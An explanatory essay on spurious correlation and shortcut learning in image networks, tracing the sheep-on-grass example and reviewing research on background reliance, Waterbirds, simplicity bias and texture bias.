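# Recognising sheep by the grass: spurious correlation in image recognition and the limits of explaining deep networks

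## The sheep-on-grass example and the ideas behind it

Image recognition is the task of naming what a photograph shows. The software that does it is now almost always a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by running it over photographs that people have already labelled. The network's output can come to depend on anything in a photograph that helps to predict the label, not just the object itself. If nearly every picture of a sheep also shows a field, the network can learn to predict "sheep" whenever it detects a field. It may then report sheep in empty fields and miss sheep indoors. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut, and the link between field and label a spurious correlation.

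### Shane's tests

The sheep example comes from Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics who also trains neural networks for their unintentional humour. In March 2018 she described on her blog, AI Weirdness, how the image service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, processed some landscape photographs. Azure captioned and tagged a picture of a green, treeless hillside, reporting sheep among other things. Shane zoomed in and found none. A second picture also got the sheep tag, though she says the sheep had been nearby and not in the frame. By her account this happened with every landscape of this type.

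She also collected examples of the opposite mistake. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats. Sheep on leashes were labelled as dogs, and so were sheep or goats in someone's arms. Sheep in water could be labelled as birds or polar bears, sheep painted orange as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

Azure reported the sheep that weren't there, but most of the missed sheep probably came from NeuralTalk2, a program that replaced the code behind Karpathy and Li's *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2015). Shane says at the end of her post that she mostly used NeuralTalk2 for the Twitter thread where she gathered such mistakes. People usually tell the example as if one network made both kinds of error, which her post does not support. Nobody has shown from these tests that either system made both errors for the same reason.

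Nobody examined the inside of either network. Shane put pictures in, read the words that came out, and inferred that the network had associated "sheep" with a sort of treeless grassiness. This partly explains the network, because it accounts for some outputs on some pictures by guessing at the cue, meaning the property of the image that the network used to predict the label. The guess may well be right. But Shane also suggests a second cue, patches of fur-like texture, which yield "sheep" when combined with a lot of green and "cat" when combined with kitchen shapes.

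The two-cue version fits the indoor pictures better than grass alone does, because a sheep in a kitchen was labelled as another furry animal rather than as a kitchen appliance. It fits the empty hillsides less well, since they have no fur, unless rocks or rough ground can pass for it. Choosing between the versions would require changing only the grass in a picture, then doing the same for the fur. Shane did not do this, and she does not say how many pictures she tried. These omissions are reasonable in a humorous blog post, but they matter more when other people cite it as evidence.

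### How the example travelled

A reprint, Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), appeared four days after the original. That August, AI Weirdness added a related case, in which a program that generates pictures from written descriptions also confused sheep with the land they stand on. By November 2019, the inference was being stated as fact. According to the web page of a radio segment, Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), a developer may believe a network is learning to recognise sheep when "it's just learning what a green grassy hill looks like".

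The example entered the research literature through *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped many separate failures under one name. The preprint opens with cows, which a network fails to recognise away from their usual grassland, and cites a published experiment. The journal version opens instead with a network that describes a grassy landscape as a herd of grazing sheep. Geirhos and colleagues cite Shane for this example and write that the caption reveals that the network used grass to predict sheep. The sheep example has weaker support than the cow example. Only the opening example changed, since both versions mention the sheepless hillside later.

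Similar stories predate the sheep example. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, retells one about a military network that was meant to spot tanks but responded to the weather, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on different days. The guide presents this story as a legend, whereas Shane published her pictures. Geirhos and colleagues list the tank story as a forerunner, alongside Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him.

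The Azure model she tried is long out of date. In October 2020 Microsoft announced a new captioning model for the service, twice as good on one industry benchmark as the model its products had used since 2015. In March 2023 it announced another replacement, Florence, trained on billions of pairs of texts and images. But Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, write that vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, still rely too heavily on backgrounds, though less than older networks did. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious correlations for such models, including one that makes them describe a person near a lake as wet.

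### What an image network takes in and puts out

An image network receives a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue, and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. In between, it multiplies and adds those numbers through a long series of layers. Most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are the multipliers. No single parameter stands for grass or sheep in any obvious way.

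A captioning service combines a vision network with other components. *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a system from Microsoft Research. The paper does not mention Azure, so this may not be the system Shane tested, but it dates from the right period. Its 50-layer vision network scores each picture for 700 concepts, learnt from a public collection of everyday photographs called COCO, and for about 1,500 kinds of object, learnt from web search results. Every concept gets its own score, so "grass" and "sheep" can both score highly. A separate language model then combines likely words into candidate sentences, and another component ranks them by how well they match the picture.

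This allows for an explanation other than "it learned grass". A caption can mention sheep because the vision network scored "sheep" highly, or because the language model has learned which words tend to go together. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often such systems name absent objects. On a standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions did so, depending on the model. To find out where the errors came from, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the same mistake. In one case, a captioner described a plate of broccoli "and a fork", but there was no fork. The image-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word-only model's top guess was "fork". Captioners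 that named more absent objects also tended to make errors like the word-only model's.

Azure's tags for the hillsides are evidence against explaining its errors by word patterns alone, if Azure, like the system Tran and colleagues built, took its tags from the vision network before composing any sentence. There is less evidence about NeuralTalk2. A program trained on many captions about cats in kitchens might write "cat" for a woolly shape in a kitchen partly because the two words often appear together in those captions.

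### Training, test sets and distribution shift

Training starts from parameters that give useless scores. The procedure runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the scores with the label, changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody gives the network a definition of a sheep. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that the developer wants some function *f* from pictures to labels but cannot specify it, and so settles for an approximation, *f\**, that fits the examples. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

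Developers usually check a network with a test set, a random share of the labelled pictures that they set aside before training. Afterwards, they measure how often the network labels those pictures correctly. This shows whether the network has merely memorised its training pictures, but not whether it relies on the wrong cue, because a random split leaves the same cue in both sets.

As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work well on new pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network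 uses. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had been relying on position. A convolutional network, a different design common in image recognition, could not have used position in this way, so the training data alone do not determine which rule a network learns.

Moving the stars is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is used on. Tran and colleagues found a large one. Human judges rated their basic system's captions good or excellent for about 73% of a sample of photographs from COCO, the collection used to train much of the system. With the same parameters, the figure was about 45% on a different set of photographs and 31.5% on pictures from popular Instagram accounts. Adding a component that replaced low-confidence captions with vaguer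 ones raised the Instagram figure to 47.9%. This made the service more pleasant to use but did not improve the vision network's ability to recognise things.

### Spurious correlation, shortcut and reliance

Suppose a training collection has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show sheep. Grass appears in 300 of the 1,000, and 90 of those 300 also show sheep. A photograph drawn at random has a 10% chance of showing a sheep, while one with grass has a 30% chance. In symbols, P(sheep | grass) ≠ P(sheep). *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses this condition to define a spurious correlation between a label and an attribute.

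The inequality only detects a correlation between an attribute and a label. A woolly coat would also satisfy it, though no one would call wool spurious, so the formula alone cannot show that grass is the wrong sort of attribute. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, stipulates from the outset that the attribute is not predictive of the label, so researchers have to judge whether an attribute is spurious when they choose it.

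Statisticians have a firmer criterion, which is that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that did. Far more often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not one a person would use (53). Many gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the developer wants. That seems right, but it leaves little room for dispute about sheep. Here, a link between a cue and a label is spurious if it holds in the training data but does not come from what the label means. "Sheep" means an animal, so its link with grass is spurious, though grass would be a legitimate cue for the label "pasture".

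*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of such links. Some exist in the world, like the link between water birds and water. Others arise only from how people collected the data, for instance when a signature in the images happens to occur with one label. Sheep and grass are linked in the world, so a larger collection of ordinary photographs will also contain the link.

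A spurious correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a decision rule in a model that uses such a correlation. The rule works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation breaks. A model need not use every correlation in its data, so *UNMASK* treats the correlations in the data and those the model has learned to use as two separate sets. Identifying the ones in use requires measuring reliance, which is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters a cue and keeps the rest of the image. If *x* is a photograph of a sheep in a field, *x′* is the same photograph with the grass replaced by gravel, and *f* is the score for "sheep", then the reliance on grass is *f(x) − f(x′)*. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 shows slight reliance, while a fall to 0.20 shows that most of the score depended on the grass.

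Shane's tests give no such number, because her empty hillsides and indoor sheep were different photographs that varied in many ways at once. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a case in which the cue is known because the researchers added it themselves. They trained a network to separate sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures that contained sheep. They left the test pictures unchanged, and the network frequently called the sheep in them cows. Grass is harder to isolate because it appears in photographs along with everything else that fields have in common.

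### When the background is useful

A good network can use the background. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night would predict the tide fairly well. For pictures, Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every regular pairing of object and background spurious. They show a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden, so the surroundings help identify the species. They also cite an experiment in which Taesiri and colleagues trained one classifier on objects cut out of their surroundings and another on backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier had misclassified.

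Two of their own examples use CLIP, a vision-language model. CLIP labelled a tight crop around a car "plug", but including the background changed the label to "car". With an apple, including the background had the opposite effect, changing the label from "apple", with 99% confidence, to "tennis ball", with 89%.

Context can help a network identify an object, or it can replace the object as the basis for the label. Grass may reasonably decide the label when a pale blob on a distant slope could be a sheep or a boulder. It has replaced the sheep if grass alone is enough to produce the label, or if a sheep in plain view loses the label once the grass is removed. Judging by the outputs, Azure's hillsides look like the first failure and the sheep on leashes like the second. These examples don't explain why training would lead a network to rely on the field when the animal is in the picture too,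 or why that rule fails where it does. Shane had only outputs to work with, so it also remains open what anyone could learn by looking inside the network.

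## How training teaches a network to rely on grass

### From photographs to a rule

People mostly photograph sheep in fields, so grass can become a cue without anyone making a mistake. Photographers' habits also link other labels to particular surroundings. ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, and developers have used it for years to train image networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, note that most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish, and that most of its pictures of butterflies include flowers.

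Training turns the correlation between grass and sheep into a rule by adjusting the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. The usual loss for one photograph is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and 3.0 when *p* is 0.05. The formula does not depend on which part of the photograph produced *p*, so a network that reaches 0.99 by detecting grass has the same loss as one that reaches it by detecting a sheep.

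Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. A model with two parameters can show its effect. Let *g* be +1 if a photograph contains grass and −1 if it doesn't, and let *h* do the same for the shape of a sheep. The model's score is *w<sub>g</sub>g* + *w<sub>h</sub>h*, and a standard formula converts this into a probability *p* that the photograph shows a sheep. Each photograph changes the grass weight *w<sub>g</sub>* in proportion to (*y* − *p*)*g*, where *y* is 1 for a sheep and 0 for anything else. A photograph of a sheep therefore raises the weight if it contains grass and lowers it if it doesn't, so the weight climbs if there are 19 sheep on grass for every one off it.

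### The best rule for the training data

Suppose half the photographs show sheep. Grass appears in 95% of the sheep photographs and 5% of the others. A shape detector responds to 90% of the sheep photographs and 10% of the others. The cues are independent given the label, so within each group the detector responds at the same rate with or without grass.

The best predictor combines the cues by Bayes' rule. It starts from the odds of a sheep before looking, which are 1 to 1, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each cue. Grass is 19 times as common with sheep as without (95 ÷ 5), and the detector responds 9 times as often (90 ÷ 10). If a cue is missing, the predictor divides by the same number instead. For 2,000 photographs, this gives:

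| Cues present | Sheep photos | Other photos | Odds of a sheep | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and shape | 855 | 5 | 19 × 9 = 171 | 0.99 |
| Grass only | 95 | 45 | 19 ÷ 9 ≈ 2.1 | 0.68 |
| Shape only | 45 | 95 | 9 ÷ 19 ≈ 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 5 | 855 | 1 ÷ 171 | 0.006 |

A sheep in a kitchen, with its shape visible, gets a probability of 0.32, so the model reports no sheep. An empty field gets 0.68, so the model reports one. These are the two errors Shane described, and here they follow from the rule with the lowest training loss of any based on these two cues. The two-parameter model can express this rule exactly, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and gradient descent will find the weights, ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for grass and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for shape.

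The rule labels 95% of the photographs correctly, but it always gives the same label as grass alone would, because shape changes the probability without ever changing the label. It misses all 50 sheep off grass and reports a sheep in all 50 grassy photographs without one. A test set from the same source would not reveal this dependence on grass. The rule would score 95% on it and a rule that used only shape would score 90%, so a developer choosing between them would pick the first. In a collection where grass was equally common with and without sheep, the first rule would fall to 50%, while the shape rule would stay at 90%.

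This result holds only if the shape detector is less reliable than grass. If the detector responded to 99% of sheep photographs and 1% of others, its ratio would be 99, the network would give a sheep off grass a probability of 0.84, and both errors would disappear. People rarely mistake a clearly visible sheep for something else, so the shape in a photograph must predict the label better than grass does. A network that makes Shane's errors therefore either has a poor shape detector or gives grass more weight than it should, given how well grass predicts the label.

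### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

To measure how much real networks rely on such cues, researchers need pictures in which they control the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a collection of these, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). The network has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the link is as strong as in the sheep example.

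Label and background define four groups. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group it labels worst. In the sheep example, it would be zero, while average accuracy would be 95%.

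Sagawa and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, already trained on ImageNet. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had memorised those 56 pictures, which helped much less with new pictures of waterbirds on land.

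Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Training minimises max<sub>*g*</sub> *L<sub>g</sub>*(*θ*), where *θ* are the network's parameters and *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss on group *g*. This raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%, because a network that has memorised its training pictures has almost no loss in any group, which leaves almost nothing to improve. Adding a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents perfect memorisation, raised the figure to 84.6%. Stopping after a single pass through the data raised it to 86.0%.

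Without group DRO, the same strong penalty cut worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. If a network cannot memorise the exceptions and its loss is an average over all pictures, it gets the lowest loss by misclassifying the smallest groups. Group DRO avoids this, but it requires a background label for every training picture, so someone has to suspect that the network will rely on the background before training starts.

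### Simple cues and starved gradients

Networks always learn the easiest solution, according to *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers who wrote the shortcut-learning paper. They add that researchers still need to work out what makes a solution easy.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring a cue's simplicity exactly, by the minimum number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as that cue allows. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the cue. If a single line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, the boundary needs one piece. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, it needs four.

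They then built pictures with a simple cue in the top half and a complex one in the bottom half. A handwritten 0 always appeared above a photograph of a car, and a 1 above a truck. Either half alone was nearly enough to identify the label, and a network given only the vehicles scored 95.4%. But four standard networks trained on the full pictures all relied entirely on the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles left their scores essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits made their predictions useless.

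In a further test on artificial data, a simple cue could predict the label 95% of the time, while each of several complex cues predicted it perfectly. Small networks learned the complex cues to 100% accuracy when the simple cue was absent. When it was present, they used only that cue, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. Preferring the simple cue therefore lowered their accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data, whereas in the sheep calculation relying on grass was the best policy for such data.

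*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined a feature more rigorously and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. It is less certain that grass is simple in this sense. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious cues tend to be the simple ones.

The bias may arise through gradient starvation, which the two-parameter sheep model illustrates. Before training, the average push on the shape weight, the mean of (*y* − *p*)*h*, is 0.40, and the push on the grass weight is 0.45. Suppose the grass weight then rises to its best value while the shape weight stays at zero. The push on the shape weight falls to 0.076, because the model now gives most photographs the right label with high probability, leaving little error for shape to correct. In this model, the photographs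 where grass points to the wrong label keep the push above zero, and training eventually reaches the right weights. Without those exceptions, the push would keep shrinking towards zero.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues' *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops a more general theory. It proves that, in a simplified network with two cues whose learning interacts, strengthening the stronger cue reduces the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. Formally, d*z*₂\*/d(*s*₁²) < 0, where *s*₁ is the strength of the stronger cue and *z*₂\* is the final response to the weaker one.

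In a demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues, a network first used both the horizontal and vertical positions of points on a plane to separate two classes. When the researchers moved the classes apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting restored the vertical cue. Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful if the dominant cue still holds in new data, since the network then has fewer chances to fit noise.

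### Why backgrounds are easy to use

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two cues and made one more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. A network that uses the less predictive cue is not necessarily making a mistake, because the best predictor may use it too. They therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on that cue minus the best predictor's reliance on it.

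When two cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. They could even rely more on a cue that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time, if the less accurate cue was 64 times as large in the input. Purely linear models showed little of this bias. The bias appeared in networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units, the kind that nearly all image networks use, and grew as the researchers added layers.

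Their theory gives a formula for how availability and predictiveness trade off in an idealised two-layer network. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when *a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂, where *a* is the cue's scale, or availability, and *μ* rises with its predictiveness. The value of *μ* is about 1.64 for a cue that is right 95% of the time and about 2.33 for one that is right 99% of the time. If the formula held for sheep photographs, grass at 95% would outweigh shape at 99% once grass was about 1.4 times as available. Real networks are far from the idealised one, so this number only illustrates how a better shape detector might fail to prevent Shane's errors.

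Grass is probably more available than the sheep partly because it covers more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size with images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. An 18-layer network relied more on the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable guide. They then trained the same kind of network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time and the background did so to varying degrees. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background all raised accuracy on these birds. Because the researchers changed the background's availability directly, their results are better evidence that availability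 matters than the observation that networks often use backgrounds.

Predictiveness and availability may be hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut label and found that it increased as the label became more correlated with the true one. It also found that the large number of landbirds in Waterbirds acted as another shortcut. About 77% of the training pictures show landbirds, so a network can get most of them right by always answering "landbird", before it has learned anything about birds or backgrounds.

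### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

A larger network can learn the bird less well than a small one, even though it has room for more complex cues. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this under one common way of training, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They gave all four Waterbirds groups the same total weight in the loss, so that the 56 waterbirds on land counted as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. A small model trained this way had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training picture had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was at least 42.4%.

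These models differed only in the size of a classifier on top of a fixed network. A second experiment varied the width of the network itself, using photographs of celebrities in which hair colour correlates with gender. Worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and rose above 60% for wide ones. When training did not give extra weight to rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size, so using a small network is not enough on its own.

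Sagawa and colleagues argue that this happens because training favours solutions that require less memorisation. In the 2,000 sheep photographs, grass gives the wrong label for 100 and shape gives the wrong label for 200. A large network can reach almost zero training loss by using either cue and memorising the exceptions, but it has half as many to memorise if it uses grass. A small network can't memorise the exceptions, so if the rare groups count heavily in its loss, it has to find a cue that works for them.

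Their simulations support this explanation. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when exceptions were rare enough and the spurious cue informative enough. When the groups were equally common, larger models did better. Throwing away most of the majority pictures also worked much better than changing how much each picture counted in training. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

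### What the network learns first

If a cue learned early can limit how well a network learns later ones, the order of training should matter. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. They laid a pattern over each photograph and varied how often it matched the label in the first stage of training. They call this frequency the cue's precision. They then tested two networks on photographs whose pattern belonged to a different label.

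When the early match was at chance, 10%, the networks labelled 30.5% of these conflicting photographs correctly and followed the pattern in 6.8%. When the early match was 75%, they labelled 8.8% correctly and followed the pattern in 74.7%. The difference came from how reliably the pattern predicted the label. Lowering the quality of the early photographs did not help if the pattern was still predictive.

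The benefit did not last through a second stage of training, in which the pattern strongly predicted the label. After one pass through this data, accuracy on conflicting photographs fell from 30.5% to 4.7% for the networks that had started with an unreliable pattern. After 48 passes, every network followed the pattern every time. The pattern is artificial and the networks were weak even at their best, so these figures are a poor guide to how strongly a network would rely on grass. But they suggest that varied early training offers little protection if a developer later fine-tunes the network on photographs of sheep in fields.

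### Retraining the last layer

All these results concern a network's outputs, and a network whose outputs follow the background may still detect the bird. Its earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and its last layer computes the score for each label as a weighted sum of those numbers. The earlier layers could represent both bird and background, with the last layer giving the background too much weight.

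To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% they got by training on balanced backgrounds. They also trained a network on a version where every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test pictures and 94% on the grey ones. The score for a whole picture was roughly the score for its background plus the score for its bird. The sheep calculation takes the same form when its likelihood ratios are converted to logarithms.

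Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers unchanged and replaces the last layer with one trained on a small, separate set of pictures in which all four groups are equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The sheep example has the same trade-off. In a balanced set, grass is equally common with and without sheep, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its best weight is zero. The weight on shape stays the same. Accuracy becomes 90% in every group, so the average on the original data falls by 5 points, while accuracy in the worst group rises from zero to 90%.

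The result suggests that the ordinarily trained network represented the bird but gave it too little weight. The network may have learned that representation before it trained on Waterbirds, because it had already trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tested networks without earlier training, using stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the complex cue in the bottom half almost completely. When the top half always matched, a new last layer could still do so if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck.

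This narrows the finding of Shah and colleagues but does not overturn it. A network can represent a cue without using it in its outputs, although it may represent a difficult cue poorly when a much simpler one is perfectly reliable. Retraining also requires examples that break the correlation, so a developer would have to collect labelled photographs of sheep off grass and of grass without sheep.

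### When the labels cannot say which cue was meant

Suppose every sheep photograph in the training data shows both grass and the shape of a sheep, and no other photograph shows either. A rule based on grass and a rule based on shape then both fit the labels perfectly, so the data do not determine the right answer for a sheep off grass. Because the two cues never occur separately, Bayes' rule gives 0 divided by 0 for a photograph with only one of them. Any preference between the rules has to come from something other than the data, such as the network's bias towards simple or available cues.

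Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied this case with their own version of Waterbirds, in which the background matches the label in all 2,066 training images. With DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

Their method, reliance shaping, supplies the missing instruction through the network's internal numbers. The researchers first took 64 birds and showed each one on both water and land, making 128 pictures. They averaged the internal numbers for the water pictures and for the land pictures, and subtracted one average from the other. The birds are the same in both sets, so the difference gives a direction that represents the background. Training then minimised

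total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × average of (reliance on the background direction)²,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, reliance is how fast the label's score changes as the internal numbers move a little in that direction. The network can keep information about the background, provided that the score doesn't depend on it.

When the whole network was trained, versions of this method reached worst-group accuracies between 93% and 97.7%. A fixed direction worked less well because training could move the background information to a direction the penalty did not cover. The researchers therefore recalculated the direction during training. In one set of runs, doing this every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

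The gain comes from the 128 extra pictures and from the researchers' decision to suppress the background as a cue, not from the original training labels. The extra pictures need no bird labels, but they must separate bird from background. The researchers could have used the same training labels to train a classifier of scenery by penalising reliance on the bird instead.

Fel and colleagues also tried to find the unwanted cue automatically. They used chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, a common treatment, and no other patient did. A language model rated features inside the network by how likely they were to be spurious, without access to labels for the drains. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Some versions of reliance shaping that used the language model's choices did at least as well as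 training on balanced data. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also chose the method's settings using patients whose drain status they knew, so the procedure still depended on knowing about the drains.

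## Whether image networks rely on texture

A developer has to know what a cue is before penalising it or collecting photographs without it, and "grass" could mean the background, the texture or the colour. The background is everything in the picture except the sheep. Texture is a fine repeated pattern, here the blades of grass, and colour is the green itself. A network that used only the colour would respond to a billiard table as it does to a lawn. One that used only the texture would also respond to grass that was dead and brown or photographed in black and white. One that used the background in some other way might respond to a fence or the line of a hill.

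A network could rely on texture without relying on the background, because sheep have texture too. If it used the wool and not the field, it would never report a sheep on an empty hillside. Of the two cues Shane suggested, treeless grassiness is in the background and fur-like patches are on the animal. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that models that answer questions about pictures often confuse an object's colour with that of its surroundings.

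Early experiments seemed to show that image networks depend heavily on texture. Later ones have made this much less certain.

### Recognition from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that cannot use the overall arrangement of a picture. A BagNet processes small square patches separately, computing 2,048 numbers for each patch and turning them into a score for every label. It then averages the scores over all patches, so where the patches are makes no difference. For example, a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

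With patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of a picture's area, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, whose results set off the boom in neural image recognition in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

So a network can do well on ImageNet without recognising the overall shape of anything. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks work this way too, since this result alone doesn't prove it. When they scrambled pictures in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed the layout, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older standard network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered parts of a picture separately and then together. If a network just adds up evidence from patches, the effect of covering the parts together should equal the sum of the effects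 of covering each one. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

A small patch can contain more than texture. BagNets detected flamingos by their beaks, and the eyes and legs of animals were also important. They mostly ignored the forest behind a deer but often identified the tench by fingers against a greenish background. A network that uses small patches may therefore rely on the animal, the background, or something else in the picture.

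### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested ordinary convolutional networks on pictures whose shape and texture pointed to different labels, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these with style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two pictures. It records that network's internal responses to the cat at each position, which preserves the cat's layout. For the elephant skin, it records only which responses tend to occur together, regardless of position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the network's responses to it match both sets of measurements.

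The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures, producing 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on a category. Four networks labelled the same pictures. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = *n*<sub>shape</sub> ÷ (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>),

where *n*<sub>shape</sub> and *n*<sub>texture</sub> count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither drop out.

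People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The researchers told a separate group of people to ignore the shape and pick the texture, but this group still often picked the shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion, though not blur. On ordinary photographs it was less accurate, and its top five labels included the correct one 82.6% of the time. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures, so the repainting had removed most of the information in small patches that helped predict the label.

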